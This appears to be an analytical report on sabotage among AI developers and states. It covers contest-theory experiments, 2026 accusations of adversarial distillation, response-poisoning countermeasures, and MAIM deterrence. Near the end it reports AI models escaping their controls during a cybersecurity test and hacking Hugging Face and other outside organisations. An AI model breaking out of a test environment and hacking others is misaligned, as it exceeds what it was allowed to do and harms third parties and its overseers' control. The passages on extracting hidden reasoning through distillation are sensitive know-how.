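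Experiments only partly support this. Stäbler (2024), in *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty*, had 195 people compete for a prize of 200 points, worth €18. They could buy effort, which improved their own performance, or sabotage, which worsened everyone else's. With $n$ contestants, theory predicts that each will buy

$$\frac{200}{n^2} - \frac{1}{n-1}$$

units of sabotage. That is 49 units with two contestants, 21.7 with three and 7.75 with five. Participants did buy less sabotage as the group grew from two to five. But they bought less than predicted in pairs and more than predicted in groups of three, four and five, perhaps because they enjoyed winning or were spiteful. Stäbler therefore doubts that sabotage is only a small-number problem.

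As a group grows, the victims' losses also fall more slowly than each saboteur's spending, because there are more saboteurs. In Stäbler's model, each contestant suffers 49 units of sabotage in a group of two and still suffers 31 in a group of five.

Each act of sabotage in this experiment hit every rival, so the experiment didn't test Konrad's argument about attacks on a single rival. *How many winners are good to have?* (Harbring and Irlenbusch, 2008) reports an earlier experiment with the same problem, which found that group size had almost no effect. Chowdhury and Gürtler point out that when an act hits all opponents, there are no untouched rivals to share the gain.

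Evidence from much larger contests fits Konrad's argument better. On the website Threadless, designers competed to have their T-shirt designs printed, in contests that averaged 407 entries, and rated one another's work anonymously. Riedl, Grad and Lettl (2024), in *Competition and Collaboration in Crowdsourcing Communities*, compared 38 million ratings by designers who were competing that week and designers who weren't. Competing designers were 0.8 percentage points less likely to give others' designs zero stars. When they voted on their own designs, they gave five stars 97% of the time. With hundreds of rivals, inflating one's own score helps far more than lowering someone else's, although the site's friendly culture may also explain their leniency towards rivals.

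### When it pays even in a crowd

An act that damages every rival at once avoids the sharing problem. If a contestant in a five-way contest halves the effort of all four rivals, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 33.3%. That gain of 13.3 points is six times the gain from halving one rival's effort, and the same as the gain from doubling its own. A saboteur is therefore more tempted to damage something all its rivals depend on than to damage a single rival, provided it doesn't depend on the same thing.

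Contestants can also share the cost of an attack. In the example with a $50 million attack, no contestant in a group of five would pay for it alone. If three of them split the cost, each would pay about $17 million for a gain worth $22 million.

A government may count the gains from sabotage differently from a company. Suppose that three of five equal developers are American and two are Chinese, and that the US government cares only that an American company wins. Halving one Chinese developer's effort raises the combined American chance of winning from 60% to 66.7%. Each American company gains only 2.2 points, but the government counts the gains of all three.

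Enmity towards one rival has a similar effect. A developer that mainly wants to stop that rival from winning doesn't care who else benefits, so it counts all 8.9 points the rival loses as a gain. Having many contestants therefore does much less to protect a developer from an enemy like this than from a rival that mainly wants to win.

### Why the ablest attract attack

Contestants are rarely equal. Suppose a leader puts in 4 units of effort and two laggards put in 1 each, so the leader wins two-thirds of the time and each laggard wins one-sixth. A laggard that halves the leader's effort raises its own chance from 16.7% to 25%, a gain of 8.3 percentage points. If it halves the other laggard's effort, it gains only 1.5 points.

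The contrast is even sharper in a contest that the best performance always wins. A contestant that is sure one rival will beat all the others needs to beat only that rival, so attacking anyone else wastes money.

Leaders can also gain from sabotage. The leader in the example gains 6.1 points by halving one laggard's effort, four times what the other laggard would gain from the same act, because the leader keeps more of the benefit. If there are two leaders with 4 units each and one laggard with 1, a leader gains 12.7 points by halving the other leader's effort, while the laggard would gain only 3.2 from doing the same. The main threat to a leader therefore comes from the laggards when it is far ahead of everyone, and from the other leader when two are close.

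*Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues, 2004) tested this with 180 students in groups of three. Each student first decided whether to make effort more expensive for either rival, then chose how much effort to put in. "Favourites" had lower effort costs than "underdogs". When participants couldn't tell who had sabotaged them, the results were as follows.

| Attack | One favourite, two underdogs | Two favourites, one underdog |
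|---|---|---|
| Underdog on favourite | 73.7% of opportunities | 49.5% |
| Favourite on underdog | 49.8% | 54.5% |
| Favourite on favourite | None possible | 61.2% |
| Underdog on underdog | 66.8% | None possible |

A lone favourite suffered more sabotage than the underdogs did, and underdogs attacked less when they faced two favourites, as expected from the arithmetic. But underdogs attacked the lone favourite only slightly more often than they attacked each other, and the difference wasn't statistically clear. Theory predicted that players who cared only about money would all sabotage one another in these games, but the students were much less destructive than that.

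Designers on Threadless were also lenient on average, but competing made skilled designers more likely than unskilled ones to give a rival zero stars, and skilled rivals were the more likely targets. *Sabotage in Contests* (Amegashie, 2013) describes a study of 1,422 judo fights in which lower-ranked fighters used more spoiling tactics, and fighters used them more against higher-ranked opponents. This pattern doesn't prove a calculated plan, though, because a weaker fighter may have little choice but to spoil a stronger one's attacks.

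A more even race can also produce more sabotage. Some British horse races make better horses carry more weight to level the competition. Amegashie reports that a study of 9,646 races in 2010 found considerably more interference between horses in these handicap races than in others. Likewise, in the simple contest model, the average gain across the six possible attacks in a three-way contest is 6.7 points when everyone is level and 5.3 when one contestant has a large lead.

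### When the target is someone else

The best target is sometimes the weakest contestant rather than the strongest. If there are several good prizes and only the last contestant misses out, attacking the weakest is a way to be sure of not finishing last. An AI company that only wants to be one of the three or four that survive might therefore sabotage a struggling rival.

A contestant may also try to sabotage rivals it could face later. *Sabotaging Potential Rivals* (Amegashie and Runkel, 2005) models a knockout contest with two semi-finals, in which players can help the weaker player in the other semi-final. With one pairing of the four players, there is an equilibrium in which only the most able player does this, hoping to meet an easier opponent in the final. With another pairing, nobody does. A leader may therefore help a weak competitor in order to hurt a strong one.

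### How expected sabotage discourages effort

Sabotage also changes how hard contestants work. Suppose one of three equal contestants is considering doubling its effort, which would raise its chance of winning from 33.3% to 50%. If taking the lead provokes one rival into sabotage that halves the leader's effective effort, the leader's chance falls back to 33.3% and the extra work is wasted. If both rivals respond this way, each halving the leader's effective effort, its chance falls to 20%, which is worse than if it had stayed level.

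Contestants who expect leaders to be sabotaged may hold back early or hide how well they are doing. In an experiment described by Chowdhury and Gürtler, players who led before the last round of a three-person contest suffered more sabotage, and the prospect of it reduced their effort in earlier rounds. When the organisers hid the interim results, early effort rose.

Openness helps AI developers trust one another to slow down, but it can also help a saboteur find the leader. Keeping models unreleased may protect a developer from sabotage by hiding how advanced it is, which also makes it hard to verify whether the developer is slowing down.

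The attacker may work less hard as well. Suppose two contestants compete for a prize worth 100, and each unit of effort costs 1. Each puts in 25 units. If one can destroy half of what the other produces, both reduce their effort to 22.2. The saboteur then wins two-thirds of the time and spends less, so its average payoff rises by 19.4, before subtracting the cost of the sabotage. An attack can therefore be worth more than the first table suggests, once both sides adjust their effort.

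Sabotage doesn't always discourage people, though. Konrad found that the possibility of sabotage can increase lobbying effort. In the experiment by Harbring and colleagues, some underdogs who had been sabotaged by both rivals worked so hard that their effort cost more than the prize was worth. On Threadless, less skilled designers were less likely to enter future contests after others had sabotaged them, but skilled designers were more likely to. If the leading AI developers are like those skilled designers, an attack might make them more determined to win.

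### Bigger prizes bring more sabotage

A larger prize spread, the gap between what the winner and the losers earn, increases the gain from both effort and sabotage, so it should produce more of each. Harbring and Irlenbusch (2009) tested this with 336 students in *Sabotage in Tournaments*. In each group of four, one student acted as an employer and chose the spread. The other three competed for 30 rounds, choosing an effort from 0 to 100 and an amount of sabotage from 0 to 50 that reduced both rivals' output.

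| Effect of 100 more in prize spread | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Each worker's effort | +29 | +11 |
| Each worker's sabotage | +8.3 | +4.1 |
| Each worker's output | +12.5 | +3 |

Effort and sabotage both rose less than theory predicted, and the shortfall was larger for effort. Each worker was sabotaged by two rivals, so about three-quarters of the extra effort was wasted. Workers averaged 5.7 units of sabotage even when everyone earned the same and they had nothing to gain by it. Some evidently cared about doing better than others for its own sake.

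When everyone in a group could exchange messages, average sabotage fell from 9.5 to 4.4, partly because the groups agreed on equal pay. The effect had disappeared by the last round, when nobody had any future cooperation to protect. Calling the harmful choice "sabotage" instead of giving it a neutral name reduced the average to 7.1.

Spanish football provides some evidence from outside the laboratory. When the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, teams committed more fouls and fielded more defenders. One study compared the league with a competition between the same teams in which the reward hadn't changed, which makes other explanations less likely. But the study counted defenders as a sign of sabotage, and defending is an ordinary part of the game.

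### Detection

Suppose a contestant caught committing sabotage loses any chance of the prize. In the simple contest, and ignoring other drawbacks, an attack is then worthwhile only if the chance of detection is below the share of all contestants' total effort that the attack destroys. If all contestants start with equal effort and a saboteur halves one rival's, this limit is 25% with two contestants, 16.7% with three and 10% with five.

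An attack on a leader is harder to deter than an attack on a laggard. In the contest with efforts of 4, 1 and 1, halving the leader's effort removes a third of the total effort, so a laggard would accept a detection risk of up to 33% to do it. It would accept a risk of only up to 8.3% to halve the other laggard's effort.

In the judo study, the number of spoiling acts rose considerably after a 2009 rule change let fighters commit one without a penalty. Sport has a referee who sees nearly everything, but in a contest without one, a large penalty may have little effect, because the victim may not know that a failure was deliberate.

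### Retaliation

If the victim can identify the saboteur, it can retaliate. With two equal contestants, a response that halves the saboteur's effort brings both back to 50%, so the saboteur has lost only the resources it used in the attack. With three, the saboteur and its victim each fall from 33.3% to 25%, and the third contestant rises to 50%. With five, the saboteur and its victim each fall from 20% to 12.5%, and the other three each rise to 25%.

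Retaliation is therefore a stronger deterrent when more bystanders stand to gain from the fight. If we ignore other downsides, attacking one equal rival is worthwhile only if the chance of retaliation is below about 44% in a three-way contest, or about 23% in a five-way contest.

Harbring and colleagues repeated their experiment with the saboteurs' identities revealed, and participants tended to attack those who had attacked them in the previous round. Sabotage became less common in unequal groups. When there was one favourite, for example, underdogs attacked in 49% of opportunities, down from 70%. But revealing identities didn't reduce sabotage in groups of equals, where the rate was 54% with identities revealed and 48% without.

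Anonymous attacks also harmed bystanders. In groups with two favourites, a favourite that had suffered one attack in the previous round responded by attacking both rivals 46% of the time when it didn't know who had attacked it, compared with 21% when it did. An AI developer that suspects sabotage but can't identify the culprit might likewise retaliate against an innocent rival.

The threat of retaliation can also fail badly. Chowdhury and Gürtler cite experiments in which players could retaliate against retaliation, and in some groups the destruction escalated and left everyone worse off.

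### Applying this to AI developers

This evidence comes from students, athletes and T-shirt designers, not AI developers. The students were playing for about €20, usually in secret and without breaking any law. A company has far more to win, but it also risks lawsuits, criminal charges and the loss of customers and staff. These penalties probably deter most illegal sabotage between companies in the same country. They do much less to deter a state project, or a company whose government approves of the attack.

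The directions of the effects are more likely to carry over than their sizes, which depend, for example, on who counts as a contestant. If the race is between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, halving one equal rival's effort raises a developer's chance of winning by 6.7 percentage points in the simple model. If SpaceXAI and Moonshot also have an equal chance, the gain is 2.2 points. If the contestants are the United States and China, it is 16.7 points, because there are no other rivals to share the benefit.

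Nobody knows how closely a developer's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. If luck matters a lot, even a successful attack barely changes the odds. But if AI speeds up its own development so that small leads become decisive, setting the leader back a few weeks could determine who wins. The pressure to sabotage would then be greatest late in the race, when the prize also looks largest.

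A firm that runs a promotion contest can discourage sabotage by reducing the prize or moving its staff to separate offices, but the AI race has no organiser. Governments can make sabotage illegal and punish companies in their jurisdiction, but they can't decide how much more the winner will earn than the runner-up.

The standard models also assume that somebody always wins the prize, so one contestant's loss must be another's gain. But an AI race could end in a disaster that leaves no winner. If racing is dangerous, an attack that slows everyone down might do some good. Chowdhury and Gürtler make a similar point about lobbying, where effort is often wasteful, so discouraging it can benefit society.

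Whether sabotage makes an AI race safer also depends on who is sabotaged. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with public information, a leader 0.5 units ahead of a fully hostile rival accepts a 50% chance of disaster. If the runner-up cuts the lead to 0.25 by sabotage, the leader takes less care and the chance rises to 75%. If the leader sabotages the runner-up and widens the lead to 0.75, the chance falls to 25%. But the attack worth making is usually the one on the leader, which makes this race more dangerous.

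## Telling sabotage from hard competition among AI companies

Almost anything a company does to overtake a leader leaves the leader worse off. A better product takes its customers, and a good job offer takes its staff. To pick out the sabotage, an assessor can ask three questions about an act:

- Does it lower the rival's performance?
- Does the actor gain only because the rival loses?
- Would it be worth doing if the rival were unaffected?

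The answers are yes, yes and no for deliberately wrecking a competitor's training run, and no, no and yes for training a better model. For other acts, the answers are mixed. Suppose a company pays $100 million to hire a rival's best engineer. If her work is worth $120 million to the company, the hire pays for itself and the rival's loss is a side effect. If her work is worth only $60 million but the rival's loss is worth another $70 million to the company, the hire is worthwhile only because it harms the rival. American antitrust lawyers have a similar "no economic sense" test, based on whether conduct would have been profitable without its effect on competition.

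The first question also needs a baseline. Refusing to sell to a rival leaves the rival worse off than selling would, but no worse off than if the two companies had never dealt with each other. The second comparison is usually fairer.

### How distillation works

Many of the public accusations between AI developers in 2026 concern distillation, which means training one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). A developer that owns the teacher can see the probability $p_k$ that it gives to every possible next token $k$. It then adjusts the student's own probabilities, $q_k$, to make this sum as small as possible:

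$$-\sum_k p_k \ln q_k.$$

The sum is smallest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. An outsider usually sees only the finished text rather than the probabilities, so they learn less from each answer and need many more answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes authorised distillation from adversarial distillation, which often relies on covert or indirect access.

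A teacher can also grade the student's answers during reinforcement learning, or write the tasks the student practises on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes both uses. It also acknowledges that leading developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, so the dispute is about who may copy whose models and by what means.

### The accusations

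In February 2026 OpenAI told US lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Suspects DeepSeek of Improving Models through Distillation* (2026). Eleven days later Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic later accused Alibaba of conducting 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks.

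The US government joined in during July, when a White House adviser accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model to build Kimi K3. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI published an advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), which names six companies and describes distillation as the core of their strategy. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) describes OpenAI's accusation against Moonshot, which followed on 30 September.

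| Accuser | Accused | Alleged scale | Stated basis for naming the accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | Account data traced to particular researchers |
| Anthropic | Moonshot | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Account data matched to senior employees' public profiles |
| Anthropic | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | Account data, and timing that fitted the company's product plans |
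| NSA, CISA and FBI | These three, Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI | Billions of tokens | Lists of the models they allegedly copied |
| OpenAI | People working for Moonshot | Part of a campaign involving 15,000 users | None |

All of these are allegations. No accused company is known to have admitted to them, and no court is known to have ruled on whether the campaigns took place. Anthropic describes its evidence in some detail but doesn't reproduce the underlying records, so outsiders can't check it.

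OpenAI's case against Moonshot rests on less evidence. The company first noticed low-level activity on 1 July. On 24 and 25 July it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and it stopped the campaign on 28 July. The operators obtained reasoning that OpenAI hides from its users, without breaking its encryption. OpenAI said people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, but it wasn't sure that all of the activity was connected. It gave no technical evidence for the link to Moonshot and told Johnson it was withholding more information for security reasons.

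Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July, so the busiest days of this campaign came too late to help train it. Any benefit would have gone to later models such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. The accusation has some independent support. The Stack reports on a paper by eight researchers suggesting that Moonshot may have found a way to obtain hidden reasoning from American models.

The agencies' advisory also has a problem with dates. It lists OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 that August, and Sonnet 4.5 that September. The agencies may have meant later versions of R1 and V3, but the period they give would still be wrong. They also list an open-weight OpenAI model, which anyone may download, among those that Moonshot copied. These slips don't show that the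 campaigns are invented, but they are a reason not to treat the advisory as conclusive.

### The replies

A Moonshot employee responded sarcastically to the July accusation of IP theft, writing that Moonshot must have trained a frontier model in 15 days, since Fable 5 went public on 1 July and Kimi K3 on 15 July. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) also quotes outside experts who called the accusations "political" and "reckless" and pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

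Fifteen days is far too short to train such a model from scratch, but it may be long enough for a final round of training on another model's answers. Anthropic says that when it released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The employee's reply therefore rebuts the claim that Moonshot built K3 from Fable 5, but not the agencies' narrower claim that data from Fable 5 helped.

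In July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the accusations as lacking "any actual evidence" and accused the United States of a double standard because American companies distil Chinese models too (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). In September, the ministry called distillation a neutral technical method and threatened countermeasures if the United States used it as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026).

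The charge of a double standard is strong against anyone who calls distillation itself theft, but much weaker against a complaint about false accounts. Moonshot publishes its weights for others to use, while Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, makes the same distinction and argues that the United States should punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation itself.

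### How much copying helps

The agencies claim that distillation greatly shortens development and cuts its cost. Anthropic makes the slightly weaker claim that Chinese progress depends "in significant part" on it. Fedasiuk thinks many people in Washington overrate distillation. He attributes DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot's work on teams of cooperating agents to its own engineers. He argues that stopping distillation would slow Chinese progress but not end it.

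The number of exchanges doesn't settle the question, because it is small compared with the data used in pretraining but large compared with the data used afterwards. If each of the 3.4 million exchanges that Anthropic attributes to Moonshot produced 2,000 tokens, the total would be 6.8 billion tokens, or about 0.04% of the 15.5 trillion on which Moonshot says it pretrained Kimi K2. But developers use much less data after pretraining, when they teach a model to reason and use tools, the skills on which Anthropic says the campaigns concentrated. DeepSeek reported about 800,000 examples for one such stage of R1's training.

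Benchmark results are ambiguous as well. A model trained on another model's answers to common kinds of problem might do well on public tests and worse on unfamiliar ones. The best open-weight models lag further behind on private benchmarks than on public ones, but training on the public test questions would produce the same pattern.

The effects of recent American countermeasures are hard to separate, which limits their value as a natural experiment. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that Z.AI's GLM-5.5 is late and attributes the delay to both tighter blocks on distillation and new limits on renting computing power abroad. The computing limits alone might be enough to cause the delay. Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to become 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according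 to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

The two causes are hard to separate because each affects the other. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) notes that distillation could undercut the chip restrictions by letting Chinese developers draw on American models. Anthropic replies that distilling at scale also requires advanced chips. Separating the two cleanly would require training the same model with and without the copied data, which only the accused companies could do.

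### Copying is mostly free-riding

Copying a model doesn't make the original worse. The copyist gets a better model of its own, and would benefit even if the original's owner never lost a customer. All three points suggest that "free-riding", OpenAI's own word, describes copying better than "sabotage" does. A copyist that lies to get access is also cheating.

In the simple contest model, sabotage and hard competition affect rivals differently. Suppose one of three equal developers doubles its effective effort by copying one of the others. Its chance of winning rises from 33.3% to 50%, and each rival's falls to 25%, whether or not it was the one copied. Sabotage would have lowered the victim's chance and raised the bystander's.

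Free-riding can still do serious commercial harm. Suppose a new model costs $1.5 billion to develop and earns an extra $300 million for each month that no rival matches it. With a six-month lead, the developer makes a profit of $300 million. If copying shortens the lead to four months, the developer loses $300 million. Developers that expect this may invest less, which would ease the race, or keep their best models to themselves for longer, which would make it harder to see who is ahead.

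### Spoiling what a copyist collects

The advisory tells American companies to "subtly alter responses" when they suspect malicious distillation, so that copying is less worthwhile. Anthropic had already said in February that it was working on ways to make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation. A developer benefits from such measures only if the copier does worse, so the measures look more like sabotage than the copying does.

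How close a defence against copying comes to sabotage depends on how well the rival's model would have done without copying. Suppose a Chinese model would solve 50% of a set of problems without copied data and 60% after training on Claude's full answers. If Anthropic removes the reasoning from Claude's answers and the score is 54%, the copyist gains less but still benefits from copying. If Anthropic plants errors and the score drops to 45%, the copyist is worse off than if it had not copied. Deliberately causing that drop would damage a rival's model, even if the rival had brought it on itself.

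There is some evidence that a developer has prepared to do this. In March 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool, and developers who read it reported an option for inserting fake tools into the data that someone copying its model would record. The option's presence in the code doesn't show how widely Anthropic used it or whether it harmed anyone's model. The agencies say Chinese companies already check the data they collect for countermeasures, so they might remove planted errors before training.

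Planted errors could also hurt innocent people. Suppose one account in 1,000 belongs to a distiller, and a detector catches 90% of distillers but wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else. Only about 15% of the flagged accounts would be distillers, and the rest would be ordinary customers getting subtly worse answers. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend altering responses to suspected distillation attempts, so some mistakes like this are likely. If errors did get into an open-weight model, everyone who downloaded the model would get them too. Refusing to answer is a better defence because it doesn't give anyone wrong answers.

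### Refusing and withdrawing access

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and gives national security as its reason. The policy costs Anthropic revenue, so it wouldn't be worth having if it had no effect on anyone in China. But it only withholds Anthropic's own help, which leaves a Chinese developer no worse off than if Claude didn't exist.

Withdrawing access from an existing customer can do more damage, because the customer may have built its business around the model. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the programming-tool maker Windsurf's direct access to Claude, with less than a week's notice. At the time, OpenAI was reported to be buying Windsurf. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic admitted the connection, telling *TechCrunch* that it would be odd to be selling Claude to OpenAI. The short notice is the hardest part to explain as ordinary competition,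 though Anthropic also said it was short of computing power.

Two months later *Wired* reported that Anthropic had withdrawn OpenAI's own access to Claude. Anthropic alleged that OpenAI's engineers had broken its terms, which forbid using Claude to build competing products. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models is standard practice. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. If it did, OpenAI lost only a tool for its engineers and the means to copy Claude.

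### Hiring a rival's staff

In the summer of 2025 Meta recruited several senior researchers from OpenAI and other developers. Sam Altman alleged that Meta had offered signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's technology chief told employees that Altman was exaggerating, and that only a few leadership roles came with packages on that scale.

Losing a key researcher lowers a rival's performance, at least for a while. But Meta was trying to rebuild its own AI work and put its recruits in charge of it, so the hires would have been worth making even if OpenAI had replaced them all the next day. Evidence of sabotage would include a company paying researchers to do nothing, or hiring a whole team just before a rival's deadline and then disbanding it.

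### Taking a rival to court

xAI, now part of SpaceXAI, sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that it had hired xAI employees to obtain trade secrets. A federal judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it didn't plausibly allege wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but she allowed xAI to file a new version. That ruling was about what xAI had alleged. It wasn't a finding that no employee had taken anything.

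In a separate antitrust suit, xAI and its sister company X accused Apple and OpenAI of shutting out rival chatbots through ChatGPT's integration into the iPhone. A Texas judge let the case continue in autumn 2025. Such a decision means only that the conduct would be unlawful if the allegations were true.

A lawsuit can hold back a rival regardless of who wins, because it takes up managers' time and exposes internal documents. In 1993 the US Supreme Court set a demanding test for when a suit is a "sham" and loses its legal protection. A suit is a sham only if no reasonable litigant could expect to win it and its purpose is to hurt a competitor through the process of litigation rather than the outcome. Applying this test is close to asking whether the suit would be worth bringing if the process did not affect the rival.

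OpenAI has accused Elon Musk, who controls xAI, of conduct that would, if true, meet all three conditions for sabotage. In an April 2025 countersuit, it alleged that he had made a sham $97.4 billion bid for OpenAI's assets to disrupt its business. A bidder who doesn't expect to complete a purchase can gain only from the harm the bid does. Musk's lawyer insisted that the offer was serious. In August 2025 a judge refused to dismiss the claim, again without deciding the facts.

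### Safety rules as a competitive weapon

Companies can also ask the government to hold a rival back. In March 2025 OpenAI urged the White House to consider banning Chinese models from sensitive uses, and described DeepSeek as state-controlled. Anthropic supports export controls on chips and uses its distillation accusations to argue for them. Critics call this regulatory capture, in which established companies use rules to protect themselves from competition. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of this in October 2025, alleging that the company was frightening people for commercial gain.

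The charge has some substance in the case of distillation. Fedasiuk wants sanctions on fraudulent extraction, but warns that making models impossible to distil would protect two or three leading developers and harm everyone else. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce says nearly 200 American startups have urged their government not to cut off their access to Chinese open models. These startups have a financial interest in keeping that access, because the models are cheap.

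The security concern doesn't depend on Anthropic's motives, however. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop the original from helping with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, treats distillation as one way for China to make up for its shortage of computing power. Anthropic has also warned that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivals Claude Mythos at hacking (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026).

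Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, whether or not it was distilled from another company's model. The danger comes from releasing a very capable model openly, and distillation adds to that danger only if it makes the release happen sooner. *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) argues that Congress should pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, and that the government should put the accused Chinese companies on a trade blacklist, to give American developers more time to make their models safe. This argument works only if those developers use the extra time to work on safety.

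Two useful questions about a security rule are whether it also restricts the company that wants it and whether a narrower rule would do as well. Asking whether the rule would be worth having if rivals were unaffected helps less, because a security rule works by restricting somebody. The legal waiting period that Amodei proposes would bind Anthropic. A ban on distilling American models would barely restrict Anthropic, so its support for one reveals little about its sincerity. A narrower rule, with sanctions limited to fraud, would deal with the false accounts and leave startups free to distil open models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that, as of mid-October 2026, Washington had not put any of the accused companies on the blacklist over distillation.

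### Is there any evidence of covert sabotage?

None of these cases shows one leading developer secretly damaging another's models, data or computers, and no well-documented public case seems to exist. The closest is an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their controls during a cybersecurity test and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for much of the industry. Hansen adds that models from Anthropic and Meta have also hacked outside organisations. The Hugging Face break-in wasn't sabotage, because OpenAI disclosed it and had nothing to gain from it, but it shows that developers have tools they could use for sabotage.

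The absence of a known case is strong evidence against covert sabotage only if sabotage would probably become public. Suppose an assessor starts with a 10% probability that it has happened. If the public would learn of it 90% of the time, hearing nothing lowers that probability to about 1%. If the public would learn of it only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to about 8%.

The lower figure may be nearer the truth. Large training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so a victim might blame a faulty chip or a software error. Even a company that discovered sabotage might keep quiet to avoid alarming its customers. In 2024 ByteDance dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with its model training, and confirmed this publicly about two months later, after rumours had spread online. The intern was working alone, and a rival with professional help would be harder to catch.

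Some things make sabotage harder to keep secret. Researchers often move between the leading companies, and a covert operation would need several people to stay silent. Listed companies, which now include Anthropic as well as Google, must disclose cyberattacks that would matter to investors. Developers have also been quick to accuse one another when they thought they had a case. But accusing a Chinese company supports policies that American developers want, while admitting that a local competitor had got into their training systems would mostly embarrass them.

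## Assessing threats of sabotage between states

The penalties that discourage companies from sabotage deter governments much less, and a government may also see a foreign AI project as a threat to its survival. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a form of deterrence based on this fear. Under MAIM, any state that tries to gain dominance through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds.

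### The proposal

The argument starts with a state watching a rival approach superintelligence. The rival may keep control of the system and gain weapons that defeat every defence, perhaps even nuclear deterrence, or it may lose control of a system that could endanger everyone. The watching state is in danger either way, so in the terms of the earlier race models its enmity is close to 1. Promises would not reassure it much. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to MAIM's critics, argues that Russia, for example, would take little comfort from an American pledge to use superintelligence peacefully.

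In Tan's model of two players close to deployment, a frightened player could protect itself only by deploying first. Under MAIM, it could also stop the rival. Possible responses escalate from covert interference to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally to wider hostilities. A state that escalates slowly gives its rival several chances to back down.

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side could destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM makes striking first the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that the two differ. They compare MAIM to American efforts to pre-empt Iran's nuclear programme, and say that MAIM doesn't depend on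 retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack.

Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* separates the prediction that states will threaten sabotage, whatever anyone advises, from the recommendation that governments make the resulting standoff more stable. To stabilise it, MAIM's supporters want states to discuss which projects would provoke a response, make the escalation ladder clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and let rivals verify what happens inside them. They also want states to avoid protecting data centres so heavily that they appear to be preparing for a race.

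Wildeford (*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*) and Delaney question whether one state could gain a decisive advantage when the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a state that fully automated AI research could turn a small lead into a huge one. This is plausible, but it makes the case for MAIM depend on AI progress suddenly speeding up.

### Deterrence with good and bad information

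Suppose state A can race for superintelligence or hold back, and state B can attack A's project or leave it alone. An attack always stops the project. The payoffs below are invented, and each pair lists A's payoff first.

| | B leaves A alone | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 0, 0 | −2, −4 |
| **A races** | 10, −10 | −3, −4 |

If B can see whether A is racing before deciding whether to attack, deterrence works. B would attack if A raced, because attacking gives B −4 and letting A race gives it −10. A knows this and holds back, because holding back gives A 0 and being attacked gives it −3, so B never has to attack.

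If B can't see whether A is racing, no pair of fixed choices is stable. A races if B never attacks, but B attacks if A always races. If an attack is certain, A does better to hold back, and then B has no reason to attack. In the only Nash equilibrium, both choose at random, with A racing 40% of the time and B attacking 91% of the time. B therefore attacks a state that was holding back in more than half of all cases.

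*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong*, a forum essay, argues that MAIM fails because it doesn't settle into a Nash equilibrium. This claim is too strong, since MAIM does settle into a peaceful equilibrium in this example when B is well informed. But the second case supports the essay's warning about miscalculation.

### Seeing a project in time

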